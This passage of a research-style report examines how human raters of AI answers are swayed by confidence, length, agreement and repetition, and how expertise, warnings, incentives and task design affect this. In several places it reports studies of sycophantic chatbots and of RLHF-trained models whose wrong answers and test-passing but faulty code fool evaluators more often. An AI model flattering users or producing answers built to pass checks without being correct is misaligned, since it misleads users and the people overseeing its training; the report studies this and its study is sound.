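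Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the country results as exploratory. They estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, or 108 effects. If no version had any effect, about five of these estimates would still be significant at the 5% level. The researchers also didn't instruct the chatbot to endorse or dispute people's opinions, so the experiment can't show whether Brazilian or Japanese users prefer sycophancy.

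### Preference data from many countries

Preference datasets with raters in several countries could help fill this gap, but researchers designed the main ones for other purposes. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents conversations in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the models' replies. All participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. The dataset can therefore show some differences between people from different countries, but not how raters respond to hedges or praise in their own languages.

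PRISM is also a poor test of verbosity. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not distort people's preferences. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the PRISM data and found that length, formatting and refusals were still at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures of qualities people had said they cared about, such as factuality. But half the replies had 57 words or fewer, so the data contain few comparisons like the one between two sentences and four paragraphs about pasta.

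Chen and colleagues also found that people differed consistently in how much weight they gave length, and those who had asked for shorter replies in their written comments gave it less. These individual differences could be just as large within one country. Participants had a median of six conversations each, too few for the researchers to estimate personal weights well. Adding personal information improved predictions of participants' choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

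Comparisons between countries also suffer from small samples. The 1,396 people in Chen and colleagues' analysis lived in 35 countries, so an even split would give 40 people and about 230 conversations per country. If each conversation counted as one choice between two answers that differed by one unit of a cue, the estimates of b for two countries would have to differ by nearly 0.4 for the difference to be statistically significant. A bias of 0.3 could be present in one country and absent in another, and the difference would often not reach significance. The real sample is less even, because it includes large groups from Britain and the United States.

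Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Because at least ten annotators judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, researchers can separate disagreement between people from differences between the prompts they saw.

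However, Zhang and colleagues were studying people's values. They prompted a model to write several answers that reflected different values, for example one that offered religious comfort and one that did not. They did not systematically vary how confident an answer sounded, how long it was or whether it agreed with the user. A researcher could measure those features afterwards, but would have trouble telling whether people preferred an answer for its confidence or for its values.

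Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each one. Two countries with the same average bias could therefore have quite different mixtures of biased and unbiased raters.

Like the reversal that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, comparisons between separate datasets are hard to interpret because their raters judged different answers. Voters on both Arena and France's Compar:IA favour longer answers, which is some evidence that the tendency isn't confined to one website or country. The estimated preference is smaller in France, but this could be because of differences in the models or the questions.

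Researchers could learn more from the Community Alignment dataset by comparing its languages directly, but they don't always use all of them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) kept only the English comparisons, from 200 annotators.

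## Are experts less susceptible?

Expertise helps raters most when it lets them recognise or check a particular error. A physics teacher would reject the wrong pasta answer within seconds, however long and friendly it was, but might do no better than anyone else with an answer about tax law. Expertise helps much less when raters already hold a position on the question, have little time, or have to judge an answer that goes beyond what they know.

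Knowing a subject is also different from using that knowledge during a task, and from being intelligent or reflective. The teacher might know that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude but not think of it while skimming their hundredth answer of the day. A careful, intelligent rater might never have learned it.

### Knowing a fact and using it

In a 2015 study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. One such statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Participants judged repeated and new statements, then answered questions that showed what they knew. Early researchers had assumed that repetition has this effect only when people don't know whether a statement is true.

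Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this might happen. In one, people search their memory first and rely on ease of processing only if they find nothing. In the other, a feeling of ease can settle the question before they search. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that ease leads them to answer "true", and G the probability that they answer "true" when guessing. The probability that they accept a false statement is then

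Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The table compares a novice who never knows the answer (K = 0) with an expert who retrieves it 90% of the time. Both guess "true" half the time, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Person | Accepts a new false statement | Accepts a repeated false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, either model | 55% | 60% |
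| Expert, knowledge first | 5.5% | 6% |
| Expert, ease first | 14.5% | 24% |

Repetition barely affects experts if people check a statement against their knowledge before relying on how easy it is to process. If people rely on ease first, repetition affects experts more than novices, because experts would otherwise have rejected nearly every false statement. In both models, experts make far fewer mistakes than novices.

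The ease-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes their conclusion. It revises the knowledge-first model to allow that people may find it easier to confirm a true statement than to refute a false one. The revised model explained seven earlier data sets about as well as the ease-first model did.

The researchers then ran an experiment for which the models made clearly different predictions. They had 198 people judge true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible ones that almost anyone would reject. The effect of repetition (Cohen's d) was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model did not. Ye and colleagues also cite studies in which repetition did not reliably make extremely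 implausible statements seem truer.

In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, they saw that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not before the statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. Relevant hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, although this time its predictions also differed significantly from the data. Some hints nearly gave the answer away, so they may have taught students the fact instead of reminding them of it.

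It is therefore still unclear whether people use ease or knowledge first. For a developer, the improvement in accuracy probably matters more, because a rater who has the relevant fact in mind while reading will catch many more errors, even if a familiar claim still seems slightly truer than it should.

### Intelligence and reflection

Intelligence could plausibly strengthen or weaken the illusory truth effect. Intelligent people may remember more of what they read, which could make a repeated statement feel more familiar, but reflective people may be more likely to question that feeling. In *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences between people in seven studies with 2,196 participants. They used reasoning and vocabulary tests, questionnaires about thinking style, and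 trick questions such as the bat-and-ball problem.

Repetition made statements seem truer in all seven studies, and none of the traits measured consistently predicted how much. The data were about 21 times as likely if intelligence made no difference as if it did. They were about eight times as likely if there was no difference linked to scores on trick questions that test whether people question their first intuition. People who described themselves as analytical thinkers were more affected by repetition in one study and less affected in another.

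The studies could still have missed a weak relationship. In five of the seven, each person judged no more than 20 statements or headlines, so the estimate of how strongly repetition affected any one person was imprecise. That imprecision would make a real correlation with intelligence look smaller. The participants also all lived in Western countries.

People who enjoy thinking may even be more susceptible to repetition. *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* (2020) reports some evidence of this when participants had received no warning. Those who enjoy thinking might think more about a statement the first time they read it, which would make it easier to process later. The same experiments found very little evidence that enjoying thinking affects "truthiness", the tendency for a claim to seem truer when a related but uninformative photo appears beside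 it.

A developer who selects annotators with a general aptitude test may therefore get people who are better at looking things up, but has little reason to expect familiar claims to influence them less. Knowledge of the subject seems more useful. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, for example, wordiness had almost no effect on the students who knew most about the subject.

### Recognising irrelevant detail

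The clearest evidence that experts can resist an impressive but empty cue comes from the 2008 study that first reported the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience. Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 novices, 22 students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience course, and 48 experts in the field to rate good and bad explanations, with and without irrelevant remarks about the brain.

Mentions of the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience. The students were about as susceptible at the end of their course as at the beginning, so a little knowledge of a field may not protect someone from its jargon. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor note in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* that other researchers have since replicated the basic effect several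 times.

The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so apparently neither length nor jargon swayed the experts. They could see that the additional sentences added nothing to the explanations. A cook or physicist could judge the table of shortened pasta times in the same way, since every row depends on a false claim about boiling water.

The comparison between novices and experts was not randomised, and the experts differed from the novices in age and education as well as in knowledge of the brain. But education alone does not easily explain the experts' lower ratings for good explanations with irrelevant additions. Those ratings suggest that the experts noticed the additions and objected to them.

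### Experts with a position of their own

Specialists are more likely than other people to have a settled view of a disputed question, which can affect how they judge evidence. In 1993 Jonathan Koehler published a study of parapsychologists, who investigate phenomena such as telepathy, and of sceptics who doubt that these exist. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study, reports that about 74 of the 195 parapsychologists and about 39 of the 131 sceptics who were sent materials replied. The respondents rated a fictitious telepathy experiment that was either well or badly designed and had either positive or negative results.

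Parapsychologists and sceptics both gave higher ratings to experiments whose results matched their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). In their written comments, sceptics criticised the well-designed experiment less than the badly designed one, while parapsychologists were equally critical of both. The sceptics could evidently recognise good methods, but the result still influenced their scores.

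Only about a third of the scientists replied, so the sample may have contained an unusual number with strong feelings about telepathy. The results alone also don't show that anyone reasoned badly, since prior beliefs can justify some doubt about a surprising result. But if a developer asks only how well a study was done, a rater who marks it down for its result is judging the method by the conclusion.

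This bias extends beyond telepathy researchers. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) reported further evidence of confirmation bias within scientific psychology. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) compared how the two groups assessed hypothetical studies that varied in design and in the strength of their results. Beliefs about the hypothesis influenced the scientists more than the undergraduates, though they influenced both.

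Everyone could recognise weak results from correlational studies, but only graduate students and faculty recognised weak results from experiments. Training in research seems to have made people better at evaluating evidence without making them more neutral about its conclusions. The scientists may simply have had firmer beliefs about the hypotheses, perhaps with good reason, because they had read more of the research.

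Doctors have to choose which evidence to look for as well as judge it. In *Confirmation bias*, Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011) gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a case that at first looked like depression. Participants made a preliminary diagnosis, then chose which of 12 further pieces of information to read. Their titles were balanced between depression and Alzheimer's disease, but the full texts pointed to Alzheimer's.

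Mendel and colleagues found confirmation bias in both groups. After the preliminary diagnosis, 13% of psychiatrists and 25% of students mainly looked for information that supported it. Psychiatrists who searched this way made the wrong final diagnosis in 70% of cases, compared with 47% for those whose search was balanced and 27% for those who mainly looked for opposing information. The 13% was only about ten psychiatrists, so these percentages are imprecise, and the difference between psychiatrists and students could be due to chance. The psychiatrists chose how to search, so those who looked for support may have differed from the others in ways that also made a wrong diagnosis more likely.

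Practising psychologists looked for supporting information much more often in a later pair of experiments. In the first, 92% did so. In the second, 131 psychologists with an average of 21 years' experience chose three times in a row, and 90% looked for support the first time, 84% the second and 77% the third. Participants in those experiments chose between confirming and disconfirming information, whereas Mendel and colleagues counted how many items of each kind people selected, which may explain much of the difference.

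Looking for support for a first diagnosis isn't always a mistake, because a doctor who asks about an expected symptom can still learn from a "no". It becomes a problem when the doctor stops too soon or asks about symptoms that the alternative illness would also cause. When 83 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists wrote their own questions about two cases, they produced many more confirming than disconfirming ones. But supervisors considered more alternative diagnoses than their junior colleagues did. Experience may therefore help clinicians think of other diagnoses, even if experts still tend to test their first one by looking for support.

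Expert annotators often have their own answer to the question, which acts as a preliminary diagnosis. A psychiatrist who has already decided that a case is depression may read a chatbot's answer mainly to see whether it matches. This saves time and works well if the psychiatrist is right. A psychiatrist who is wrong may mark down the better answer more confidently than a novice would.

### Specialists checking AI answers

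Programmers are a good test of whether expertise protects raters, because they can often check an answer by running the code. In 2024 Samia Kabir and colleagues compared answers from an early version of ChatGPT with human answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions, 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were verbose. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with the human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, often because it was comprehensive and well written, and they overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time.

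The programmers preferred the human answer in most cases, so the style of ChatGPT's answers did not override their judgment. They usually identified obvious errors, but often missed or underestimated errors that they could have found only by running the code or reading its documentation. The percentages are rough because there were only 12 participants, but the difference between obvious and hidden errors is what we would expect if expertise helps by making errors recognisable.

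In the same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested evaluators under time pressure, giving them three to ten minutes to decide whether a language model's answer was correct. Some answers were about long passages of text, and others were programs, which experienced programmers judged. Evaluators accepted 41% of the incorrect answers about texts that the model gave before RLHF training and 65% of those it gave afterward. For programs, the figure rose from about 30% to 48%.

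The evaluators could test the programs, but the later programs more often passed their tests while failing on other inputs. Checking an answer therefore helps only if the check is thorough enough to find the error. To separate the effect of time from that of the harder material, a researcher would need to give some evaluators the same programs and a whole afternoon to evaluate them.

Kabir's and Wen's groups studied models that are now far behind the best ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. Studies from 2025 tested newer models on a wider range of professional work. In one trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six clinical cases, along with advice from GPT-4o. One group received only correct advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning,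 compared with 85% for the first. Medical knowledge did not stop the errors from affecting the physicians' decisions. It may have limited the damage, but the trial had no comparison group of laypeople to test this.

Expert evaluators may also give weight to presentation. OpenAI's GDPval project had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI models' work with that of other professionals, without telling them which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results, and OpenAI reported that it did particularly well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, whereas GPT-5 did so on accuracy. This is a reason to ask experts about accuracy and presentation separately, although a preference for attractive slides is partly legitimate, since a client may well want them. The experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, slightly less often than InstructGPT's contractors did on simpler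 tasks.

Experts can also misjudge how much an AI tool has helped them. In 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 programming tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. They were experts on the code, but they never saw how long the same tasks would have taken them without AI. Their ratings of the tool would therefore have been a poor guide to whether it had saved time.

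These results fit the idea that expertise helps when an error can be recognised or checked, but they do not test it rigorously. The experiments differ in their subjects, models and instructions, and none varied expertise, time and the difficulty of checking together. A better experiment would give programmers and non-programmers the same faulty programs, some that crash at once and others that fail only on rare inputs. It would randomly vary how long people had and whether they could run the code. If the idea is right, the programmers' advantage should be large for crashes, small for hidden errors under time pressure, and larger for hidden errors when they have more time and can run the code.

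### When the model knows more than the rater

An expert can have the same bias towards confidence, agreement and length as a novice and still choose well, as long as they notice the error. Suppose a correct and an incorrect answer otherwise seem equally good, but the incorrect one has the three cues from the pasta example, which together add 0.9 on the choice model's scale. A rater who notices the error always chooses the correct answer, while one who misses it chooses the correct answer only 29% of the time.

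| Share of errors the rater notices | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|
| 80% | 86% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 0% | 29% |

As models improve, the remaining errors are likely to be the ones experts find hardest to spot. The same expert could therefore move down this table over the years without becoming more biased. Below about 30%, the incorrect answer wins most of the time. A developer who had tested the expert on an older model's errors would not expect this.

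As models improve, an expert's disagreement with one also becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose an expert is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and a model is right on 95%, with their mistakes independent. They will disagree on about 23 of every 100 questions, and the model will be right on 19 of those. An expert who marks down every answer that contradicts their own will catch four of the model's five errors but also reject 19 correct answers. An expert who always defers to the model will reject no correct answers but will also miss all five errors.

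The disagreements are still useful if someone can check them. In this example, checking just the 23 disputed answers would reveal four of the five errors without penalising the model for the 19 it got right. This depends on the expert forming an opinion before reading the model's answer, because an expert who reads a persuasive answer first may no longer disagree with it. Checking disagreements also works less well if the model has learned the same misconceptions as the expert, since they will then agree on more wrong answers.

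Some answers are much easier to check than others. A programmer can run code that they could not have written, and an accountant can add up a column of figures without knowing how the model chose them. There may be no quick way to test a long-term business plan or an unfamiliar medical treatment, so even a specialist has to rely partly on how convincing the answer seems. Hiring raters with better credentials will not solve this problem if the model knows more than they do.

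## Can people learn to rely less on these cues?

People can learn to ignore a misleading cue, or even to interpret it the opposite way, if they get quick and clear feedback. Raters and chatbot users seldom get such feedback. Warnings have had mixed success in reducing the illusory truth effect, and paying people for accuracy has had almost no effect. Asking people to judge whether a claim is true when they first read it has worked better. Most of this evidence concerns repeated statements. There is much less evidence on how to reduce the influence of confidence, agreement and length, or on people who rate AI answers.

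### Why the cues usually work

Suppose half the claims a person reads are true, and 70% of the true ones read fluently, compared with 40% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a fluent claim is true is

P(true | fluent) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.64

A claim that reads awkwardly is true only a third of the time, so someone who accepts fluent claims and rejects awkward ones will be right 65% of the time. But if a chatbot writes 95% of its claims fluently, whether they are true or false, a fluent claim is true 50% of the time, and the same habit is no better than guessing.

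In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue that people are justified in relying on ease of processing to judge truth as long as most of the statements they encounter are true. They think this condition usually holds, because speakers mostly say what they believe. In their example, 90% of the statements a person has met before are true, and the person accepts 60% of them, about the rate in an earlier experiment with students. The person is then right about 58% of these statements (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

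The example is weaker support for relying on ease than it seems. Someone who accepted every statement would be right 90% of the time, because 90% of the statements are true. Reber and Unkelbach also assume, to keep the calculation simple, that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, so ease can't help anyone tell them apart. A rater choosing between two conflicting answers needs a cue that helps distinguish true statements from false ones.

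They do give a reason why ease might help with this too. The Great Pyramid, for example, has only one true height but many possible false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one. Popular misconceptions are an exception, because many people repeat the same false version.

Other researchers also defend relying on fluency. *Fluency Heuristic* (Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues, 2008) showed in four experiments that how easily something comes to mind can be a fair guide to real-world quantities. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) draw on a later review by Herzog and Hertwig to argue that people have good reason to trust ease as a source of information. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that increasing one's belief in repeated statements improves accuracy when their source is credible.

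If Reber and Unkelbach are right, people should stop relying on ease of processing only where it is no longer a valid cue. People can sometimes do this. They often judge which of two cities is larger by which name they recognise, but according to Reber and Unkelbach they discount recognition when they know it has another cause, as with Chernobyl, which is famous for its nuclear accident. A rater who keeps in mind that chatbots write nearly everything smoothly might discount smoothness in the same way.

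### Reversing the link between ease and truth

*Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested whether people learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. Participants first saw statements that were obviously true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminium is heavier than gold". One group saw the true statements in easy-to-read colours and the false ones in hard-to-read colours. Another group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged obscure claims, such as how cactuses reproduce. The first group judged easy-to-read claims true more often, and the second group judged hard-to-read claims true more often.

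The training also transferred to repetition. People who had learned that false statements came in easy-to-read colours later treated repetition as a sign of falsehood.

Later experiments suggest that the link between repetition and truth is harder to reverse. In one, 45 students judged 60 obvious statements, with feedback after each. Students whose practice statements varied in colour reversed their judgments afterwards. Those who practised with repeated statements still tended to judge repeated statements truer, even though every repeated statement in their practice had been false. In a second experiment, students practised with colours and then judged statements that varied in both colour and repetition. The practice reversed the effect of colour on their judgments but not the effect of repetition. The groups were small, but the results make sense if people have heard true statements repeated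 all their lives and have had little reason to connect truth with the colour of print.

People may also apply a rule only in the situation where they learned it. Reber and Unkelbach compare this to reading murder mysteries. Experienced readers know that the obvious suspect is never guilty, but they don't apply that rule to real crimes. An annotator could likewise learn to distrust polished answers during a training exercise and go back to trusting them in ordinary work.

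People can interpret the same cue differently depending on the question they are asked. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition raised people's ratings of both how true and how fake information was. This suggests that raters might respond differently to a familiar claim if a developer asked which answer contains more errors instead of which is more accurate. A developer could easily test this by asking half the raters one question and half the other.

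Training should also avoid replacing one bias with another. If every polished answer in an exercise is wrong, raters may learn to prefer clumsy answers, which would make b in the choice model negative instead of zero. A better exercise would include equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in each style and tell raters after each choice which answer was correct. To find out whether the training had lasted, the developer would need to test raters again weeks later, on new subjects and without feedback.

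### What people learn from using chatbots

People learn much less from ordinary experience than they did in Unkelbach's experiment. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, had 527 people read claims about invented brands, some labelled as advertising and others as findings from scientific studies. For one group, 60% of the claims were advertising and 20% came from studies. For the other group, these proportions were reversed.

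Repetition made claims seem truer in both groups. People who had mostly read advertising did not become more wary of familiar claims, though the experiment was large enough to detect even a fairly small difference between the groups. These readers could use the labels, but nobody told them which claims were false.

People may instead become more sceptical of everything. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed unfamiliar statements with either blatantly true or blatantly false ones. When the others were blatantly false, people found the unfamiliar statements less credible, whether new or repeated. A user who has caught a chatbot in several absurd mistakes may likewise trust all its answers less.

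General scepticism could stop a user from acting on a wrong answer, but it wouldn't help a rater choose between two answers if it lowered trust in both equally.

Chatbot users also get feedback slowly. A user who asks 20 questions a week and finds out each week whether one of the answers was right would need more than a year to get as much feedback as the students got from their 60 practice statements. The students got their feedback immediately, and in their practice the cue predicted the truth perfectly.

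Feedback can mislead users who check some kinds of answers more than others. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 confident answers and 100 hesitant ones, and 20 of each are wrong. A user who checks 10% of the confident answers and 30% of the hesitant ones will find about two confident mistakes and six hesitant ones. If the user remembers the mistakes but not how many answers they checked, hesitant answers will seem three times as likely to be wrong. This pattern of checking is plausible, since participants in Sah and colleagues' experiment were less likely to pay for information about a confident adviser.

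There is little sign that users tire of agreement. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood as time went on, but those results don't show whether they got better or worse at noticing mistakes. To find out, researchers could give the same people matched pairs of correct and incorrect answers before they start using a chatbot and again several months later. Only some users would regularly learn which of the chatbot's answers had been wrong.

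### Warnings

How well a warning works seems to depend on when people receive it. Experimenters often tell participants before the first reading that some statements will be false. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020) found that the illusory truth effect was more than twice as large without this warning, and the difference was still present three to six days later. A warning given only just before people judged the statements had no detectable effect.

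In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.34 in studies with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 in studies without one, but the difference was not reliable. Jalbert and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they deliberately varied the warning, while the studies in the meta-analysis differed in many other ways. Ye and colleagues suggest that a warning may add little when participants already have to judge truth at the first reading.

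People can also be warned about the illusory truth effect itself. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) tested such warnings in two experiments in *Unveiling the truth*. In the first, they described the effect and asked participants to avoid it by considering whether they had already seen each statement, but this did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders and questions to check that participants had understood, and the effect became smaller but did not disappear. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) nevertheless count warnings among the effective ways to counter it.

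Warnings take little effort to add, but a warning in a rating task often comes too late. Raters may have first heard a popular myth at school and many times since, so the warning reaches them just before their final judgment of the claim, and warnings given at that point had no detectable effect. A warning could still help with claims that raters first meet in an AI answer, especially if they see those claims again later.

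Telling people that a particular statement is false seems to work much better. In an exploratory analysis, Ye and colleagues found that this feedback reversed the illusory truth effect. The average effect was −0.91 when the feedback was immediate and −1.12 when it was delayed. When false statements were labeled, the average effect was 0.04, which is effectively none. These averages are imprecise because they come from only two, seven and five effect sizes, respectively. A developer who discovers an error in an answer could still reasonably notify the people who read it, though the main difficulty is finding the error.

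### Judging truth at the first reading

*An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) asked people to act as fact-checkers when they first read a statement. In the third experiment, 68 students read true statements and false ones, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Some students rated how interesting each statement was, and others rated how true it was. All the students then rated the truth of both these and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). A final test showed which of the facts each student knew. The table shows the average truth ratings for false statements.

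| First task | Knew the fact? | New statement | Repeated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | Yes | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Rate interest | No | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| Rate truth | Yes | 2.44 | 2.32 |
| Rate truth | No | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Rating truth first removed the effect of repetition only when students knew the relevant fact. When they didn't, repetition raised their truth ratings by about as much as it did for students who had first rated how interesting the statements were. In a fourth experiment with 89 students, the benefit again depended on knowledge, this time after a two-day delay. Brashier and colleagues conclude that judging truth prompts people to use what they know.

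Bell and colleagues' second experiment is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Its 519 participants judged the truth of each product claim when they first read it. The illusory truth effect disappeared, although the brands were invented and nobody could have known anything about them. Participants also gave slightly lower final ratings to claims they had seen labelled as advertising, which had not happened when people only read the claims. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their earlier verdict and rely on it instead of on how easy the claim is to process.

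If so, the effect may disappear partly because people stay consistent with their first judgment, which could itself be wrong. The protection also seems to fade as people's memory fades. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the effect returned after a week, even though people had judged whether the statements were true when they first read them.

The method has worked for news headlines as well as for trivia and advertising. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) tested it on headlines in two experiments with 575 participants in total. The method is also fairly quick. In Brashier and colleagues' first experiment, people took about 5.6 seconds to rate the truth of a statement and 4.1 seconds to rate how interesting it was. An extra 1.5 seconds per claim would add 36 seconds to a comparison of two answers with 12 claims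 each. This estimate covers only the judgment, and looking up an unfamiliar claim would take far longer.

### Paying people to be accurate

Careless raters might do better if they had a reason to try harder. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested this with 321 people, who read 60 statements and then judged whether those and 60 new ones were true. One group gained 10 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each mistake, so they could earn up to €12. A second group gained or lost half as much, and a third received only the €4 that everyone was paid.

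Across two groups offered bonuses and one offered none, people judged 63% of repeated statements true and 51% of new ones. Payment did not reliably change this gap. In an unplanned analysis that combined the two bonus groups, the gap was about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the group without a bonus. Payment did not make people more accurate either. People offered a €12 bonus were right 52.1% of the time, and those offered no bonus were right 52.5% of the time.

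People playing for €12 put in somewhat more effort, taking about 4.2 seconds per judgment compared with 3.8 seconds for those without a bonus. The extra time could do little to help them, because the statements were obscure and the researchers had asked them to switch off their phones. Annotators who can search for evidence might benefit more from a bonus. But paying for accuracy can't easily replace better knowledge. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth is not a sure bet to accuracy, study finds* (2021) describes another experiment in which a $1 bonus and repeated reminders changed nothing, even for people who like to think analytically.

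A developer also has to know the correct answer before it can pay raters a bonus for giving it. In practice, this means hiding some questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and basing the bonus on those. Raters who recognise the hidden questions may take care only with them.

### Considering the opposite

Motivation to be fair does little to help people who don't know what they are doing wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite possibility or gave them material that made it more obvious. Both approaches reduced bias more than asking participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

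A rater could apply the method by asking whether an argument would seem as good if it supported the other conclusion. This might lead them to check answers they agree with as closely as answers they disagree with. In the earlier example, the rater found 60% of the mistakes in answers that contradicted their view and 30% of those in answers that agreed with it, and chose the agreeing answer about 65% of the time. If asking the question raised the 30% to 50%, they would choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time.

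Considering the opposite is the remedy most relevant to the agreement heuristic, but the experiments were not about AI answers. It also takes time, and a rater who knows nothing about the subject may not be able to think of a good argument for the other side. A developer could supply one, similar to the material Lord and colleagues gave their participants.

### Changing the rating task

Developers can also change the rating task, most directly by requiring raters to fact-check the answers before choosing one. In the earlier example, where the wrong answer had all three cues in its favour, the correct answer won half the votes if raters noticed 30% of errors. If checking raises that to 60%, the correct answer wins about 72% of the votes.

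Hiring more raters won't make the ratings more accurate unless the raters also check answers better. In a hypothetical example, if each rater chooses the correct answer half the time, a majority of five does no better than one. If each is right 72% of the time, a majority of five independent raters is right about 86% of the time. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with fewer comparisons and more careful checks. The developer should also choose at random which claims to check, because raters who choose for themselves may pick the ones that sound hesitant.

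Separate scores for accuracy and style would show when a rater liked an answer without believing it. But the scores would probably not be fully independent, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text even though they marked those errors separately. If different people scored accuracy and style, one person's overall impression could not affect both scores, but this would require twice as many raters, and those judging accuracy would still see the style. The developer could instead give the accuracy raters a list of the answer's claims in plain wording. This would remove most of the cues, but a person or another model would have to write the list without introducing errors.

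A developer could reduce the influence of agreement by hiding the user's opinion from annotators. The annotator in the pasta example would see the question "How does altitude affect cooking time?" and both answers, without the remark that the user was exactly right. They could no longer favour an answer for supporting the user, but they might still favour one that matched their own belief. They also couldn't judge how well an answer dealt with the user's mistake, which is part of being helpful.

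Using third-party raters keeps the user's message intact and removes the pleasure of being praised, but outsiders know less about what the user needed. The developer could ask outsiders to judge accuracy and ask users only whether the answer was useful. This might produce less sycophantic preference data, but that is still a conjecture.

AI-written critiques have more experimental support. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they were given critiques written by a language model. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to find bugs in code. Reviewers wrote more complete critiques with its help, but the model also reported bugs that didn't exist.

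These false alarms matter because a critique can be as fluent and confident as the answer it criticises. Suppose a model finds the error in an incorrect answer 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent error in a correct answer 20% of the time. Raters choosing between two such answers reject one if it is the only one with a reported error. Otherwise they rely on the cues, which lead them to the correct answer 29% of the time, as in the earlier example. Overall, they choose correctly about 73% of the time. If the model reports nonexistent errors in half of all correct answers, they choose correctly only about 55% of the time. A developer should therefore test critiques on correct answers as well as on answers with known mistakes.

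## What happens when a model is trained on a tendency that raters share?

Recruiting more raters averages out mistakes that differ between raters, but not a tendency they share. Training can enlarge a small shared bias because it repeatedly reinforces the answers with the highest scores. The result also depends on what else the developer rewards, and current models from different companies behave very differently.

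### Shared and independent errors

Suppose every rater has a b of 0.3 in the choice model, and two equally good answers differ by one unit of the cue. A single rater chooses the answer with more of the cue 57% of the time. A majority of 101 raters, voting independently, chooses it about 93% of the time. The extra votes reduce the role of luck, so the bias decides the outcome more often.

A developer might hope that raters from different countries or professions would cancel out one another's biases. Let the bias of population d be

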